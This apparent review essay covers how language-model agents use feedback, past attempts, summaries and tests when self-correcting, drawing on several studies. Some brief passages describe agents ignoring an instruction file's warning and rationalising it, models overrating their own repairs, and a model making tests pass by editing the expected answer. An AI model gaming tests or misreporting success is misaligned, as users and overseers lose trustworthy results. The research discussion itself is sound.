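Without tests to show when a program was already right, the model kept editing and broke some programs that had worked. With tests but no lessons, it found errors but didn't fix more of them. Each step in the table is a difference of only four problems out of 50, so chance may explain some of the pattern.

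In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) argued that much of the reported success of self-correction came from feedback that a model wouldn't normally have. They asked models to answer a question, review the answer and answer again, for up to two rounds. In one version, the researchers compared each answer with the correct one and stopped as soon as it was right. In the other, the model had to decide for itself whether to change its answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on school mathematics (GSM8K), multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge (CommonSenseQA) and questions that combine several facts (HotpotQA).

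| Model and test | First answer | Two rounds without the key | With the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 25.0 | 29.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 80.0 | 85.5 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 43.0 | 59.0 |

With the answer key, scores could only rise, because no right answer could turn into a wrong one. Random guessing could produce part of the gain. CommonSenseQA has five options per question, so a guesser that takes over GPT-3.5's wrong answers and picks untried options at random would correct half of them within two rounds, on average. That would raise the score to 87.9 percent, close to the 89.7 percent that GPT-3.5 reached. A guesser that knows its last answer was wrong but forgets which options it has tried would pick from all five each time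 and reach only 84.5 percent. For such guessers, the feedback adds about 9 points and the record of attempts adds another 3.

These models are old, and several of the drops for GPT-4 amount to just a few questions. The newer experiments are on agents that work on whole programs.

### Estimating success without a test

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models repair 100 programs from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of difficult software tasks. Fresh sessions of the same models estimated the chance that each repair was right. These sessions could read the code but couldn't run it. Those asked during the work saw the actions so far, while those asked afterwards saw only the finished repair. The table gives average estimates in percent.

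| Model | Repairs that worked | Estimate a quarter of the way through | Three quarters through | After the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35 | 67 | 47 | 73 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22 | 87 | 67 | 77 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27 | 58 | 17 | 61 |

Claude's estimate three quarters of the way through was 10 points too low, although the abstract says all results show overconfidence. The history of actions made the models more doubtful, by about the same amount whether the repair later succeeded or failed. Seeing the finished repair did not make the models better at telling good repairs from bad ones. Given one repair that worked and one that didn't, GPT rated the working one higher 58 percent of the time, Claude 55 percent and Gemini 51 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Estimates made before any work began were slightly better (62, 64 and 53 percent), but the differences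 could be due to chance.

Asking the models to hunt for bugs helped more. The share of failed repairs given an estimate of at least 70 percent fell from 72 to 45 percent. In one case, a model gave an estimate of 85 percent to a repair that added a single plausible line. When asked to hunt for bugs, it followed the data further, noticed that a later function would still leave out the new field, and gave the repair 25 percent. With GPT, however, the instruction lowered the estimates almost equally for good and bad repairs, so it did little to help the model tell them apart.

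In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models for an estimate after every tool call in their own sessions. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, whereas Claude Opus 4.5 became more doubtful in the other study. The studies used different models and prompts, and the other study had a fresh session make the judgment. A model judging its own session may be influenced by its earlier optimism, while a fresh session asked to look for signs of confusion is less likely to adopt that optimism. Neither study tested this explanation.

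### Past attempts and their scores

Feedback could also help a model over a series of attempts. In another of Barkan and colleagues' experiments, a model was offered nine programming tasks in a row, of which it could solve about half. It earned a dollar for each success and lost one for each failure. All its earlier submissions and results stayed in the context. At the ninth offer, every model still predicted that it would succeed more than half the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had learned to decline about half the offers by then, while GPT-4.1 had hardly changed. The models that earned more did so mainly by declining more work, not by getting better at telling which tasks they could solve.

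In that experiment, attempts and results always appeared together. Two other studies tried to separate their effects and came to opposite conclusions. *Reward Is Enough* (Song, Moeini and colleagues, 2025) gave GPT-4.1 all its earlier answers, each with a numerical score, and had it try again, up to 50 times. The task was the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers to make 24. The model found a correct solution to 90 percent of the problems, compared with 49 percent when the tries were independent and 44 percent with Reflexion. Setting all the scores to zero or keeping only the last three attempts made the results worse.

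The scores in that game were GPT-4.1's own ratings of how likely each step was to lead to 24, not evidence of whether an attempt worked. The improvement therefore shows what a model can do with its own judgments on a task where checking is easier than solving. Giving attempts a score of zero is also different from giving them no score, because the zero labels good attempts as failures too.

*Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?* (Kwon, Koh and colleagues, 2026) used real test results and changed only the scores shown with each attempt, which were true, reversed, random or left out. Reading earlier attempts helped Qwen-3.5-9B in both programming and a science game, but the kind of score made little difference. Even with reversed scores, the model did much better than it did with no attempts to read.

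One study compared six models on 60 problems each, keeping the earlier attempts the same and changing only their scores. Only 14 of the 360 combinations of model and problem met the study's criterion for sensitivity to the scores. This result is less decisive than it sounds, because the criterion requires true scores to give better results than both random and reversed ones, and it counts every tie as insensitivity. If there were no ties, about 49 of the 147 combinations in which earlier attempts helped should have passed by luck alone. So there must have been many ties, perhaps because the model solved the problem whatever the scores were.

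The clearest result comes from a test of copying, in which the researchers showed Qwen ten of its earlier programs for a problem and counted how many new programs had the same structure as one of them.

| What the context contained | New programs that matched an old one |
|---|---|
| No earlier programs | 16.3% |
| Programs without scores | 34.3% |
| Programs with true scores | 30.5% |
| Programs with true scores, and an instruction to try something different | about 30% |
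| Programs that all had a score of 0 | about 27% |
| A written reflection on the programs | about 12% |

Kwon and colleagues found that seeing a program made the model more likely to write it again, even if the program had failed. The order in which the programs were listed mattered more than their scores. When the best program was moved to the end of the list, the model's rate of copying it rose from 3.0 to 13.2 percent. The study tested only small and mid-range models, and larger ones may use scores better.

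### Repeating known failures

Harnesses normally add both a failed action and the response to it to the context. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), a study of small models that repeat a call they have just seen fail, points out that the model then sees the exact wording of the failed call, followed by a message that it didn't work. If seeing a call makes the model more likely to produce it, keeping the failed call in context can lead the model to repeat it. This could also explain how a model can list the same directory hundreds of times with every earlier call still in its context.

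A written warning doesn't always prevent repeats. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) describes agents that ran machine-learning experiments. Training for 100 epochs, or passes through the data, had failed, and the agents' instruction file included a warning not to test it again. They still tested it at least six times across several runs, on the grounds that the context was different. A setting that fails in one experiment can work in another, but the agents needed a reason to expect that here. The paper treats their justifications as rationalisations.

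An agent may also know that an attempt failed without knowing why. *LongPuzzleBench* (2026) tests this with a puzzle about unscrewing bolts. After a failure, the researchers restored the same board and restarted the agent with its history cleared, with its history and a summary, or with a structured account of what it had done, what went wrong and what to try next. All 24 summaries they examined gave execution or missing observations as the cause of the failure. Fifteen included instructions to continue or retest the failed plan, and none included a different plan. An agent that reads such a summary knows what it tried and that it failed, but has the wrong explanation for the failure.

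*Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents* (2026) has a good design for testing which part of a retry helps. Its agents act by writing programs. After a failure, some try again without feedback, while others get feedback from a different failure at the same task. If that helps as much as feedback on the agent's own failure, the benefit comes from general information about the task, not from learning what went wrong in this attempt. In another condition, the agent sees its failed program and is asked to edit it, and in another it gets a critique without the program. But the instruction also changes when the agent sees the program, so comparing these two conditions doesn't isolate the effect of seeing the attempt.

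### Continuing from a summary

In long sessions, a model often works from a summary of its earlier attempts. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) lists five coding agents, including Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, that summarise automatically once the history reaches a set length. In *AutoCompact* (2026), researchers trained a model to decide for itself when to summarise. Its summary should keep established findings, the state of the code and the remaining steps, and leave out unnecessary details of earlier exploration.

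Which details a summary can leave out depends on what the model has to do next. A summary of the date repair might say that the program works after changes to the offset function and the time-zone table. That is enough if the model moves on to another feature, but if the user asks for the same repair in a second program, the model also needs to know that the first edit alone gave 13:00. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) states this limit formally. The model writes the summary before the later question arrives, so the summary can't depend on the question. Each new summary builds on the last one, so it can lose more details but can't recover any. *CliffCompaction* (2026) adds that repeated summaries can also distort details.

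Summaries can still be more useful than the full record, as the copying experiment suggests. *SWE Context Bench* (2026) found that short, precise summaries of earlier work helped coding agents more than raw logs did. One useful summary named the function argument that caused duplicate menu entries and explained how a database join produced them. A vaguer summary said that limiting the choices for a field could produce duplicate options, but didn't explain why.

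A precise summary can also be wrong. *Lessons from Luck* (2026) studies whether the lessons agents write for themselves let chance results influence their next decision. In the example with methods A and B, one success in four comes from B, the worse method, so an agent that wrote "use what worked" after a single success would recommend B a quarter of the time. The problem grows when agents have no outside results. *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (2026) describes agents that score their own attempts before anyone knows whether they worked, then look up the attempts with the highest scores. This search favours attempts that the agent has overrated. A summary that keeps the test output next to the lesson at least lets a later reader check the lesson.

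### When the present state is enough

Sometimes a model doesn't need to know what it tried. Reinforcement learning usually describes a task as a Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the present state and the chosen action: Sₜ₊₁ ~ p(Sₜ, Aₜ). If the model can see the whole state and knows what each action does, knowing the past doesn't help it choose. In the date repair, the files are on disk and the tests give the same result every time, so the model can run the tests and decide whether to continue without knowing how many edits it has made.

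The restored puzzle board is also a complete state, so a perfect player wouldn't need to know about the failed attempt. A player that can't work out the solution from the board benefits from knowing about it, because the failure rules out one plan.

A model that is still learning which methods work needs to know how often it has tried each one and with what result. The order of the attempts doesn't matter as long as each method's chance of success stays the same. It does matter if, for example, a software library changes halfway through, because failures from before the change may no longer show whether a method works. The order also helps in finding the cause of a failure. If the tests began to fail after the third of five edits, the final files show all five edits but not which one caused the failures.

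The number of failed attempts matters when a fault may be temporary. Suppose a service is permanently down in 1 percent of sessions, and in the rest each call independently has a 10 percent chance of failing. After one failed call, the chance that the service is permanently down is about 9 percent, so it makes sense to try again. After three failures in a row, it is 91 percent. A model that has lost count and sees only the latest error would treat each failure as the first. The harness can keep the count instead. In *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), it retries certain failed calls up to twice, after one and two seconds, and then leaves the decision to the agent. The paper cautions that two failed retries don't prove a fault is permanent.

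### Tests that miss the requirement

All of this assumes that the result is right. A test checks particular inputs, but the user usually wants the code to work on others too. If only one of the twelve tests in the date repair uses a summer date, an edit that adds an hour from April to September could pass them all even though it gives the wrong time for most of October in Europe.

Tests that the model writes itself are only partly outside evidence. The computer runs them, but the model supplies the expected answers, and if it has misunderstood the task, the program and the test can share the mistake. Shinn and colleagues measured how often such tests misjudged programs on two sets of Python problems. When a program passed all of GPT-4's own tests, it was still wrong in 1.4 percent of cases on HumanEval and 16.3 percent on MBPP. On MBPP, 59 percent of the programs that failed the model's tests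 were correct. Their method, Reflexion, raised the score on HumanEval from 80 to 91 percent but lowered it on MBPP from 80 to 77 percent.

Tests written by professional programmers also have gaps. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) examines repairs that pass a standard benchmark's tests without solving the problem. If SWE-bench Pro shares this weakness, fewer of the repairs in Kaddour and colleagues' study worked than passed the tests, and the models were even more overconfident than reported.

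A model may need to know what it changed to judge how much to trust a passing test. Twelve tests could all pass because the model corrected the time-zone table, or because it changed the expected answer in the test from 14:00 to 13:00. If the record of its edits is gone, the model has to open the test file and compare it with what the user asked for.
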